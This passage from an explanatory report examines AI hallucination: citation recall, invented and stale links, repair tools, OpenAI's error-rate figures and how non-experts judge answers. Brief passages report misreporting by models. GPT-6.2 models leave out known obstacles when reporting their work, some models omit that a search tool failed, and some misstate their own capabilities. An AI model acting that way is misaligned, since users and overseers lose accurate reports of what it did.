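Hirsch and colleagues compare the later stages to a game of telephone, because each component works from the previous one's summary, and facts and citations can get lost. They measured how often the attached sources supported claims that needed a citation. This rate, called citation recall, was 59% in AI-Q's final reports, 29% in MS-Agent's and 7% in TrajectoryKit's.

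In AI-Q, 85% of the errors in the final report arose in the component that assembled it. About three in ten of the report's errors were claims that went beyond the material this component had received. The rest were citation errors, such as dropping a reference or keeping only one of the two a sentence needed. MS-Agent sometimes cited its internal notes by number, which is useless to a reader. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, often attached an invented statistic to a real source. None of these systems is ChatGPT, but MS-Agent runs on OpenAI's GPT-5 models, and the work involves the same steps as ChatGPT's.

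Some systems attach almost no references. *DREAM* (2026) tested three open-source research agents. Smolagents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the best reports but scored under 5 out of 100 for citation integrity, mainly because it rarely tied a claim to a particular source. Readers can't trace long stretches of such a report to any source.

The model can also write a claim from memory and then look for a page to cite. Rao and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Wallat and colleagues in which up to 57% of the citations in search-based answers were added this way. The page may well support the claim, but it may also only resemble it.

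A reference can contain errors even when it points to the right paper. In the BibTeX test, only 51% of all references and 46% of GPT-5's were correct in every detail. Of the 1,372 faulty references, 895 had one or two wrong or missing details, and 14 had clearly been swapped for a different paper. A missing issue number makes a bibliography incomplete but doesn't stop readers from finding the paper.

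### Invented links and dead links

A broken link may point to a page that has since disappeared or to one that never existed. To tell these apart, Rao and colleagues requested every address, then searched the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, for those that failed to load. They did not count refusals of access as failures, since these usually come from working sites that block automated requests. They classed a failed link as stale if the archive had a copy of the page and as hallucinated if it did not.

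Their first set of addresses came from stored answers to the 100 research questions of DeepResearch Bench, which they call DRBench. They report 53,090 addresses in total, including 23,269 from the ten systems they analysed. The table shows the results as percentages of each system's links.

| System | Links | Not loading | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
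| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9 | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with search | 296 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
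| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5 | 13.3 | 5.2 |

Between 5% and 18% of links failed to load, and between 3% and 13% had apparently never existed. OpenAI's four ordinary search models produced about 110 broken links. The archive had no copy of any of them, which suggests that the models generated those addresses instead of copying them from search results. But about two thirds of the broken links from OpenAI's deep research had once been real pages, so it had probably found them through a search.

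Together, the two deep research agents hallucinated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight search models. That comparison is misleading for ChatGPT users because nearly three quarters of the agents' links came from Gemini. OpenAI's deep research hallucinated a smaller share of its links than any of OpenAI's search models did.

Rao and colleagues call their hallucination rates lower bounds, but the true rates could be either higher or lower. The archive is incomplete, and a real page missing from it would count as invented.

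The second, larger set contained 168,021 web addresses, collected when three newer models, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered ExpertQA questions written by specialists in 32 fields. About 8% of the addresses did not load, with rates ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude's links failed 4.0% of the time in mathematics but 17.4% in healthcare and medicine, where GPT-5.1's failed 7.1% of the time and Gemini's 5.3%. According to the paper's appendix, the addresses came from the search tools' records of the sources they had returned. Some may never have appeared in an answer, so the figures partly measure how many search results had broken links.

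The number of links a model produced was a poor guide to their quality. GPT-5.1 produced 46 per question, over four times as many as Gemini, and its failure rate was twice as high (8.5% against 4.2%). But Claude had the highest failure rate, 9.4%, with 28 links per question.

### A test of automatic repair

Rao and colleagues also built urlhealth, a tool that a model can use while it writes. The tool requests a web address and reports whether the page is live, dead but archived, or probably invented. If the website blocks the request or the response is otherwise unclear, the tool reports "unknown". The three newer models answered 435 of the ExpertQA questions with urlhealth available, and could replace a bad link and check again as often as they needed.

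The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same paper lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as probably invented, which conflicts with the 0.6% figure unless the 1.8% includes links the model later dropped.

The low figures also leave out the unknown links, which made up 20% of GPT-5.1's total. Rao and colleagues opened a sample of unknown links from the earlier answers in a real browser and found 11% of them dead. If the same share of GPT-5.1's unknown links were dead, they would add about 2 percentage points to its rate of broken links, which would still be a large improvement over 16%.

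A model also has to act on urlhealth's warnings. The smaller GPT-5 nano kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected, and 7.5% of its links were still broken after as many as 14 rounds of correction.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced all the models in this study, and later ones seem to produce fewer bad links. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with web search. One of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links failed.

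### Working links that do not support the claim

To find an unsupported citation, someone has to compare the cited page with the sentence, because a working link can lead to a page that doesn't support it. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) automated this comparison. A model extracted each statement and its link from a report, a program fetched the page, and the same model judged whether the page supported the statement.

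In OpenAI's deep research, 78% of citations were supported, compared with 81% for Gemini's agent and 90% for Perplexity's. GPT-4o with ordinary search had a higher rate than deep research, at 88%, but gave fewer than five supported citations per task, while deep research gave about 41. At a 78% rate, those 41 would come with about a dozen unsupported citations, and nothing on the page marks which ones they are.

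Onweller and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers tested separately whether a citation's link works, whether the page is on the right topic, and whether the page supports the facts in the sentence that cites it. The table shows the percentage of citations that passed each test for six of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 94 | 48 |
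| GPT-5.2 | 98 | 92 | 59 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99 | 87 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94 | 81 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97 | 84 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99 | 96 | 77 |

These figures are much lower than the 78% to 90% from 2025, but they don't show that citations got worse, because the counting method was strict. Onweller and colleagues treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it, so if a model took only the last of three sentences from the source, the other two could count as failures. They also counted uncertain cases as unsupported. The gap between the second and third columns is more informative. It shows how often a page on the right topic doesn't support the sentence, a problem readers will miss if they check only the page's subject.

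Longer searches made citations less accurate. When Onweller and colleagues allowed GPT-5.4 more tool calls (searches and similar actions), the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 79% with 2 calls to 46% with 10 and 17% with 150, though nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. The share for Claude Opus 4.6 fell less, from 80% to 58%. They suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources, which fits the errors that Hirsch and colleagues found in summaries of several documents. A deep research report that cites a hundred pages may therefore need more checking per claim than a short answer that cites three.

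Medical answers have the same problem. Wu and colleagues' SourceCheckup study (*Nature Communications*, 2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions. Half came from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions, according to Everything PR News, and GPT-4o wrote the other half from Mayo Clinic texts. Models without web access gave valid web addresses only 40–70% of the time. GPT-4o with web search avoided this, but its sources did not support about 30% of its individual statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

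The problem persists in OpenAI's GPT-6 models. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked them and several Claude models whether anyone had already studied particular research questions. One question was whether a model could use a handful of people's past decisions to predict what personal information they will share. GPT-6-Sol said this had been studied ("Yes—substantially") and cited a paper that had tested other privacy settings with much more data on each user.

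In a set of 40 such questions, the models' answers included 43 claims that a cited paper had answered the question or come very close, and 34 of those claims were wrong. Zyskind had chosen questions from newly accepted papers, so close matches were bound to be rare and the error rate is higher than it would be for ordinary questions. But the same models rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims when they checked the cited papers separately, so they could detect most of the errors they had made while writing the answers.

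### What the remedies catch and miss

Developers have four main ways to make citations more reliable, and each deals with a different fault.

| Remedy | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Allow links only to pages the system has opened | Invented addresses | Pages that later disappear, and pages that do not support the claim |
| Tie each claim to a passage in the source | Claims with no matching passage | Passages taken out of context, and errors in the source |
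| Have a model check each claim against its source | Many unsupported citations | Sources it cannot open, and its own mistakes |
| Look references up in a curated database | Wrong or missing details | Works outside the database, and real works that do not support the claim |

Rao and colleagues recommend the first remedy to prevent fabricated links, and suggest that OpenAI's deep research may already use something like it. The restriction is easy to enforce because the system records every page it opens.

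ChatGPT's search citations show which sentence in the answer a source is cited for, but not where in the source the evidence is. A reader checking a claim against a forty-page report has to find the relevant passage themselves. By contrast, Anthropic's Citations API, a service for software developers, provides passage-level citations, which give the exact position of the supporting text in the source document.

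Giving the writing model passages from the original sources also helps. When Hirsch and colleagues replaced AI-Q's research notes with source excerpts, the share of claims with adequate citations rose from 65% to 70%, and the share of citations that supported their claims rose from 88% to 94%. Telling the model not to use information without a citation raised the share of adequately cited claims by the same amount. However, about 4% of AI-Q's excerpts and 6% of MS-Agent's had lost context they needed.

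Separate checking works best on unsupported claims. In a larger test with constructed questions, the models in Zyskind's study rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims about how closely a paper matched a question, and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. When Zyskind then built answers directly from the models' separate judgements and paper checks, the share of GPT-6-Astra's answers with a plain statement that the question was still open rose from 8% to 95%. Only asking models to state their judgement first helped much less, because they still exaggerated the earlier work in the rest of the answer.

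The checker needs access to the source, which paywalls can prevent, and it may be less accurate on real references than on a test set. Rao and colleagues cite one checking system, CiteAudit, that was 97% accurate on generated examples and 90% on real ones. Checking every claim also takes time and computing power, which may be one reason chatbots do not do it for every answer.

Curated databases are best at correcting the details of a reference. Rao and Callison-Burch tested clibib, a tool that fetches records from publishers and library databases, and had the models correct their references against those records. The share of references with every detail right rose from 51% to 78%. Users would probably see a smaller gain, because the researchers had used clibib to build much of their answer key and looked up each paper by its known address, identifier or title, which someone with a doubtful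 reference may not have. When GPT-5 had to find the identifier itself, its share of fully correct references still rose from 46% to 69%. About one lookup in nine found nothing, most often for AI papers and recent work.

A model that searches a database of real documents can still misread them. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested legal research tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters had marketed as grounded in their own collections of cases and statutes. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. The test counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it, so a lawyer could look up a cited case and find that it was real but did not support the tool's claim.

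## How to measure how often ChatGPT is wrong

The commercial legal tools hallucinated on one in six to one in three queries. In OpenAI's own tests, 0.8% of the claims in answers from GPT-5.2 Thinking, a ChatGPT model, were wrong, according to the AI news site Aigazine. Both figures may be sound, because the legal study counted whole answers to legal questions, while OpenAI counted single claims in answers to prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations. A hallucination rate also depends on whether the model could search the web, how serious a mistake must be to count, who grades the answers and how the test treats "I don't know".

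### Which questions, and with or without search

OpenAI publishes many of its error rates in system cards, which describe its tests of a new model and the safeguards it added. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT, describes tests on three sets of prompts. One set represents ChatGPT conversations that involve a lot of facts, another consists of conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error, and the third contains difficult medical, legal and financial questions, which OpenAI calls high-stakes. OpenAI chose all three to show where its models are most likely to hallucinate, and warns that the results do not measure how often ChatGPT is wrong in normal use.

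A test built from conversations that users flagged can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose two equally good models each get 10 questions in 100 wrong, but mostly different ones. On a test made of the older model's 10 failures, the newer model would get about nine right and the older one none. The effect is weaker in practice, because testers run the older model again and it may not repeat its mistakes. A bigger problem for non-experts is that users can only flag the errors they notice. If the woman with the sore back believes the advice about the four-hour gap, she won't report it, so the test won't include it.

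Search also affects the result. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 system card, gives a claim error rate of 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. When Kalai and colleagues tested GPT-5 on SimpleQA without search, it got 44% of the questions wrong. The lack of search and SimpleQA's harder questions probably both contributed to the higher rate. To measure the effect of search alone, a tester would have to ask the same model the same questions with and without search.

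An error rate measured with search on also won't apply if the search fails. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test where the task would normally require a search but the search tool was unavailable. OpenAI counted how often the model's final message omitted this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol omitted it ten times as often as the newer GPT-6 Astra. A user who isn't told would mistake an answer from memory for one based on current web pages.

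### From single claims to whole answers

A low claim error rate can still mean that many long answers contain a mistake. If each claim has a probability *p* of being wrong, and the errors are independent of one another, the probability that an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 0.8% of claims are wrong, an answer with 30 claims would have a 21% chance (1 − 0.992³⁰) of containing at least one error.

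Errors are rarely independent, though. If ChatGPT invents the Hartwell and Osei trial, it may also invent its sample size and result, which puts three errors in one answer and, for a given claim error rate, leaves fewer in the others. The response error rate is lowest when wrong claims appear only in answers that are wrong throughout, and it then equals the claim error rate. It is highest when no answer has more than one error, and it is then *n* times the claim error rate. The table gives these limits for a claim error rate of 0.8%.

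| Claims in the answer | Lowest possible response error rate | If errors are independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.8% | 5.5% | 5.6% |
| 30 | 0.8% | 21% | 24% |
| 100 | 0.8% | 55% | 80% |

According to Aigazine, OpenAI found at least one major error in 5.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's responses. If 0.8% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, answers with about seven claims would have that error rate. Seven claims is a plausible length for a chat reply, but a deep research report can contain a hundred or more, so the 5.8% does not apply to it.

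The response error rate counts only responses with major errors, while the claim error rate also counts small errors. In the GPT-5 chart, gpt-5-thinking has a claim error rate of 4.5% and a response error rate of only 4.8%. Its responses had 7.2 correct claims on average, so they must also have had about 0.34 wrong ones. If all the wrong claims had been in 4.8% of the responses, each of those responses would have contained about seven. More likely, many responses had only small errors. If the errors were independent, about 29% of responses would have contained at least one error of some size.

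A claim error rate also falls when a model adds easy facts. The invented reply about ibuprofen made three claims, two of them false. Adding seven true sentences about what blood pressure is would have lowered the claim error rate from 67% to 20% without improving the advice.

### Who grades the answers

People can't check thousands of answers by hand, so OpenAI uses a language model with web access to look for factual errors. This model also makes mistakes, and they matter more as error rates fall. Suppose 1% of claims are false, and the model catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the true claims. The measured error rate will be 1.9%, almost twice the real one.

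If the reported error rate is 0.8%, false alarms can account for at most 0.8% of claims, but the reported rate doesn't limit how many false claims the grader misses. If the grader catches only half of them, a real rate of 1.6% will appear as 0.8%. It might miss a false claim that many websites repeat, for instance, because looking it up would seem to confirm it.

In Zyskind's study, the models that checked claims about earlier research missed about one wrong claim in eight. Judging whether a paper answers a research question is harder than checking a date, so OpenAI's grader may do better on ordinary facts.

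### OpenAI's figures from o3 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI has changed its tests several times since 2025. The table lists its main comparisons between an older and a newer model. Only the percentages in the two GPT-5.6 rows can be compared with each other, because those rows used the same prompts and the same older model. The other rows used different tests or prompts.

| Older model | Newer model | What OpenAI tested | Result |
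|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Claims in ordinary conversations, with search | 12.7% wrong, then 4.5% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Claims in replies to prompts like real conversations | 1.1% wrong, then 0.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | Claims on high-stakes and user-flagged prompts | 52.5% and 37.3% fewer wrong |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fact-heavy, user-flagged and high-stakes prompts | Roughly 60% fewer errors on each |
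| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Luna | The same three sets | Over 60% fewer on high-stakes prompts, roughly 30% fewer on the others |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | "Internal hallucination benchmark" | 12.2%, then 4.2% |

The reasoning model o3 had a reputation for hallucinating when it came out in 2025. The news site Candid.Technology reported that o3 made more claims than the two models OpenAI compared it with, so it produced more correct claims and more hallucinated ones. OpenAI said it needed more research to explain the result. OpenAI describes gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3, and gpt-5-main, the faster version of GPT-5, as the successor to GPT-4o.

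The claim error rate was about two thirds lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, and the share of responses with a major error fell from 22.0% to 4.8%. gpt-5-thinking still made 7.2 correct claims per response, compared with o3's 7.7, so the improvement did not come from saying much less. The faster model improved less. Its claim error rate was 9.6%, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o, and 11.6% of its responses had a major error, compared with 20.6%. It also made fewer correct claims per response (5.9, down from 6.8), so shorter answers may explain part of its improvement.

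OpenAI's cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 give different error rates for GPT-5 Thinking. The GPT-5 card lists error rates of 4.5% for claims and 4.8% for responses, while the GPT-5.2 card, as Aigazine reports it, lists 1.1% and 7.3%. A better model or an easier set of questions would not easily explain why the claim rate fell by three quarters while the response rate rose by half, so OpenAI probably changed how it counted errors. Comparing the 4.5% for GPT-5 in the first card with the 0.8% for GPT-5.2 in the second would suggest that errors had fallen by 82%, but the GPT-5.2 card's own comparison shows a fall of 27%, from 1.1% to 0.8%.

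Progress was also uneven. In the same card, GPT-5.1 Thinking did worse than GPT-5 Thinking, with error rates of 1.5% for claims and 8.8% for responses. Aigazine puts the improvement in GPT-5.2 at roughly 30 to 40%, but the published rates give a reduction of 21% to 47%, depending on the older model used for comparison and whether claims or responses are counted.

GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's default model in May 2026. In *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, Peters reported OpenAI's results for The Verge as reductions from GPT-5.3 Instant. A reduction of 52.5% could mean a fall from 20% to 9.5%, or from 2% to just under 1%, and the difference would matter to a patient. The May and August reductions can be combined only if OpenAI used the same prompts and grader for both. If it did, GPT-5.6 Sol would make about a fifth as many errors as GPT-5.3 Instant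 on high-stakes prompts, but OpenAI warns in its cards that scores from different cards are generally not directly comparable.

### The free model and the flagship

ChatGPT runs on several models, and the best published result may come from a model that a given user doesn't have. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship model and Luna as the fastest and cheapest in the family. In August, Plus and Pro subscribers got an updated Sol, with a slider for how much effort ChatGPT puts into a reply. Users on the free and low-cost Go plans got a different default model, evidently Luna, since it is the only other model in the August card.

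Luna and Sol can be compared using the August results, because OpenAI measured both against GPT-5.5 Instant. For every 100 errors that GPT-5.5 Instant made on fact-heavy prompts, Luna made about 70 and Sol about 40. Free users could therefore expect about 1.75 times as many errors as subscribers on such questions. On high-stakes prompts, the two models made about the same number of errors.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to subscribers and business customers in September. Later that month, it introduced two cheaper models trained with similar methods, and said that they shared Astra's advances in factuality (*Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*). An October update to both models came with its own card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), whose section on hallucinations covers only conversations that users had flagged.

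The reasoning setting also matters. OpenAI says that the lowest settings account for the vast majority of ChatGPT use, but its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports each model's best score at any setting, from tests outside the ordinary ChatGPT product. Someone who pays for Astra and asks it a quick question is therefore not using it under the conditions that produced the 4.2%. More encouragingly, OpenAI's system card reports that Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on flagged conversations was especially large at very low reasoning settings.

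The newest card is OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Its opening list of main findings, which Mowshowitz (2026) goes through in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, includes no factuality rate. It does say that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about when reporting on their work. *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园), reported that developers who tried GPT-6.2 saw more hallucinations despite its strong benchmark results. Such complaints are a reason to test the model properly, but they do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many good answers went unmentioned.

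### What the 4.2% measures

The fall from 12.2% to 4.2%, which looks like the clearest sign of progress in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, may mainly reflect how often the model misstates its own capabilities, rather than facts about the world. OpenAI lists the benchmark under "Alignment", next to tests of whether the model stays within its permissions. The same section describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" in which Astra made fewer misleading claims about its own capabilities. OpenAI also reports that in one evaluation, Astra was three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misstate what it could do. Since 12.2 is 2.9 times 4.2, the benchmark is probably that evaluation.

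If so, the 4.2% covers statements such as "I have checked your calendar" from a model with no access to the calendar, and would not show whether the model invents drug trials. The system card's test on flagged conversations is better evidence of factual accuracy. It measures whether a response contains any error and whether the response repeats the error the user reported. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both. OpenAI expects error rates on these conversations to be much higher than in normal use.

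The 4.2% figure also changed twice in its first two days. In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement. The earliest copies, from the afternoon of 3 September, gave 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By 5:20 p.m. the figures were 2% and 9.4%, and by the time the article appeared the next day they had returned to their original values.

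Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that a company can quickly rerun a test under different conditions to get a better score for its marketing. They also said the system card gave "barely any details about the evaluation" behind the hallucination benchmark and omitted even the number of test items, which determines how precise the result is. With 500 items, the usual 95% margin of error around 4.2% would be about 1.8 percentage points either way, and with 5,000 it would be about 0.6. The drop from 12.2% is too large to be chance in either case, but readers also need to know what the items were.

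An OpenAI spokesperson replied that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. The spokesperson said the company had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimate of the performance available to users. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, agreed that scores often shift just before a launch and suggested that companies report what changed in the test when they revise a number.

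The reply in Forlini's article explains why a score might change, but it also gives readers less reason to trust the score. A few points of variation hardly matter on a test where models score 80%, but they could double a hallucination rate of 4.2% or bring it close to zero. The reply also doesn't address the missing details. Later in September, OpenAI expanded the card's explanation of its alignment tests and corrected some health scores, but the hallucination benchmark doesn't appear in the log of those changes.

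### Short-answer tests, and what to do with "I don't know"

A response that says only "I don't know" contains no factual claims, so it can't raise either of OpenAI's error rates, and a model that never answered would score 0% on both. The GPT-5 chart also gives the number of correct claims per response, which helps to rule out that a model scored well by not answering. But it doesn't show what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. Tests with short questions can show this, because each response is right, wrong or an abstention.

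Testers still have to choose what to divide the number of wrong answers by. The table below uses Kalai and colleagues' published SimpleQA results for four models tested without the consistency check. The last two columns are calculated from rounded numbers and may be off by a few points.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of answers given | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
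|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 28% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 47% | 86% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 45% | 48% |

Gemini 3 Pro has the best result in every column except the last, where it has the worst. It answered the most questions correctly, but almost always gave a wrong answer to the rest instead of abstaining. Claude Opus 4.5 answered the fewest correctly and abstained on about half of the others. For someone who already has an answer, the relevant measure is the share of given answers that are wrong, which was lowest for Gemini on these questions. The last column matters more to someone about to ask a question that may have no findable answer.

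AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, calculates its hallucination rate the same way as the last column. Aigazine reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered about 50% of the test's questions correctly and had a hallucination rate close to 89%. The 89% must be a share of the half it didn't answer correctly, so the model was wrong on about 44% of all questions and abstained on about 6%. The result resembles GPT-5's on SimpleQA. A newer model that knows more can be more accurate and still guess nearly every time it doesn't know the answer, which ordinary grading rewards.

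SimpleQA Verified is a corrected version of SimpleQA. An accuracy score on either version doesn't show whether the model got the remaining questions wrong or admitted that it didn't know. Anthropic's system card for its Claude Mythos Preview model treats that difference as a matter of honesty. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web page summarising the card, Anthropic's definition of honesty includes not guessing when confidence is low. The page also reports that the model had the best results of any Claude model tested on nearly every honesty measure.

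AA-Omniscience has the advantage of coming from a firm independent of OpenAI, whereas SimpleQA is OpenAI's own test. Both tests put the same questions to rival models, but they are less like ordinary use than the conversations behind OpenAI's system cards. Few people ask ChatGPT for a single obscure date with search turned off, and tests of short answers don't measure the errors in a page of advice.

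### What a published rate means for one question

A published error rate is an average, so it can hide large differences between questions. Suppose nine in ten of ChatGPT's claims concern familiar subjects and 0.2% of those are wrong, while the rest concern obscure subjects and 6.2% are wrong. The overall claim error rate is then 0.8%, the same as the rate for GPT-5.2. But an answer with 30 independent claims would have a 6% chance of containing an error if the subject was familiar, and an 85% chance if it was obscure. Non-experts often can't tell which kind of question they have asked, because a subject that is new to them may be well covered in the training data or hardly covered.

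If published figures show that a newer model makes fewer errors than an older one on the same prompts and with the same grader, the newer model is probably the better choice for similar questions. A long answer is more likely to contain an error than a short one from the same model. Results for the flagship model may not hold for the free version. When a report gives only a percentage reduction in errors, readers also need the starting rate to work out how many errors remain.

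The woman with the sore back asked a medical question, so the high-stakes prompts are the closest match. If she uses the free version, the August results suggest that it was much less likely to give her false advice than in July. She still can't tell from those results whether the advice about the four-hour gap is wrong.

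## How people without expertise judge an answer and its sources

Readers who can't judge the content of an answer have to go by other signs, such as its length, how sure it sounds and whether it has links. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how well this works in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). They showed each of 301 American adults 40 questions with a language model's answers, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 for multiple-choice exam questions, and from a version of GPT-4o for trivia questions.

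Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations did little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rated a randomly chosen right answer as more probable than a randomly chosen wrong one about 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw and the explanations did not convey, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

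On the exam questions, participants also gave their own answer after reading the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time, so they were about as accurate as it was. Participants scored 51% with GPT-3.5, which scored 52%, and 45% with PaLM2, which scored 47%.

Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. The choice of questions may explain part of this, because the researchers included many that the models answered with low confidence. The models got only 50% to 63% right, and people used to better results would have expected more. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

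### Length, detail and contradictions

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Long versions typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, in about nine words. Participants trusted longer answers more, but the extra words did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

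Explanations had a similar effect in an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). In it, 308 American adults answered factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. In a pilot study, fewer than half the people had got each question right. Participants saw an answer from "Theta", a fictional model that was right half the time, before giving their own. Some of Theta's answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. The table shows the percentage of participants' answers that were correct. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

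| What Theta showed | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong | Overall, with Theta right half the time | Overall, if Theta were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67 | 22 | 45 | 63 |
| Answer and explanation | 78 | 17 | 48 | 72 |
| Answer and links | 73 | 32 | 53 | 69 |
| Answer, explanation and links | 80 | 23 | 52 | 74 |

Without links, adding an explanation made participants more likely to accept Theta's answer, whether it was right or wrong. This helps people if the model is accurate but harms them if it isn't. The last column assumes that people would treat a better model's answers the same way, which the experiment did not test.

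Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted 70% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 83% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations. Some participants evidently noticed the contradictions, which took only arithmetic. But the researchers had not assigned the contradictions at random, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap. Checking for contradictions also wouldn't help the woman with the sore back, because the advice about the four-hour gap is consistent with the rest of the reply.

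### Confident and hedged wording

Steyvers and colleagues also had the models begin their answers with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". For all three models, participants' confidence fell as the wording became less certain. When the researchers kept only the ratings of answers whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a reanalysis of existing ratings, and the researchers did not run a new test on people who always saw matching wording.

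Participants did not answer the exam questions more accurately when the wording matched the model's confidence. Someone who doubts an answer in physics or law still has to find the right one, and participants in the experiment had no other source to consult. Hedged wording is therefore most useful to people who can get help elsewhere.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, used colours instead of words to show uncertainty. Their 4,927 American participants read answers to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules, and rated their trust on a seven-point scale. The answers came from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. One group saw statements marked in green if they matched other content online, and in orange if they conflicted with it or had no match. This group rated their trust 0.16 points lower than people who saw plain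 text. Answers with only orange marks scored 0.34 points lower than answers with both colours.

Li and Aral conclude that showing a model's confidence lowers trust whether the confidence is high or low. However, no participants saw answers with only green marks, which indicated high confidence, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of high confidence. More worryingly, participants who saw the highlighting spent about five seconds less on each answer. The marks were meant to show them what to check, but they may have simply dismissed the marked answers.

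Hedging made little difference to whether users questioned an answer in real conversations. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 answers from chatbots, mainly ChatGPT, together with the user's next message. When an answer contained uncertain wording, the ratio of users who asked for evidence or confirmation to users who carried on was 10% higher, and the ratio of users who disputed the answer to users who carried on was 4% higher. Even these small differences may not be due to the wording, because chatbots may hedge more on questions that people would have checked anyway.

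### Links as a sign of reliability

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues tested whether citations raise trust even when they have nothing to do with the answer. The 303 participants each asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in GPT-4's replies from 1 to 10. Each reply came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links to relevant web pages, while others got links taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

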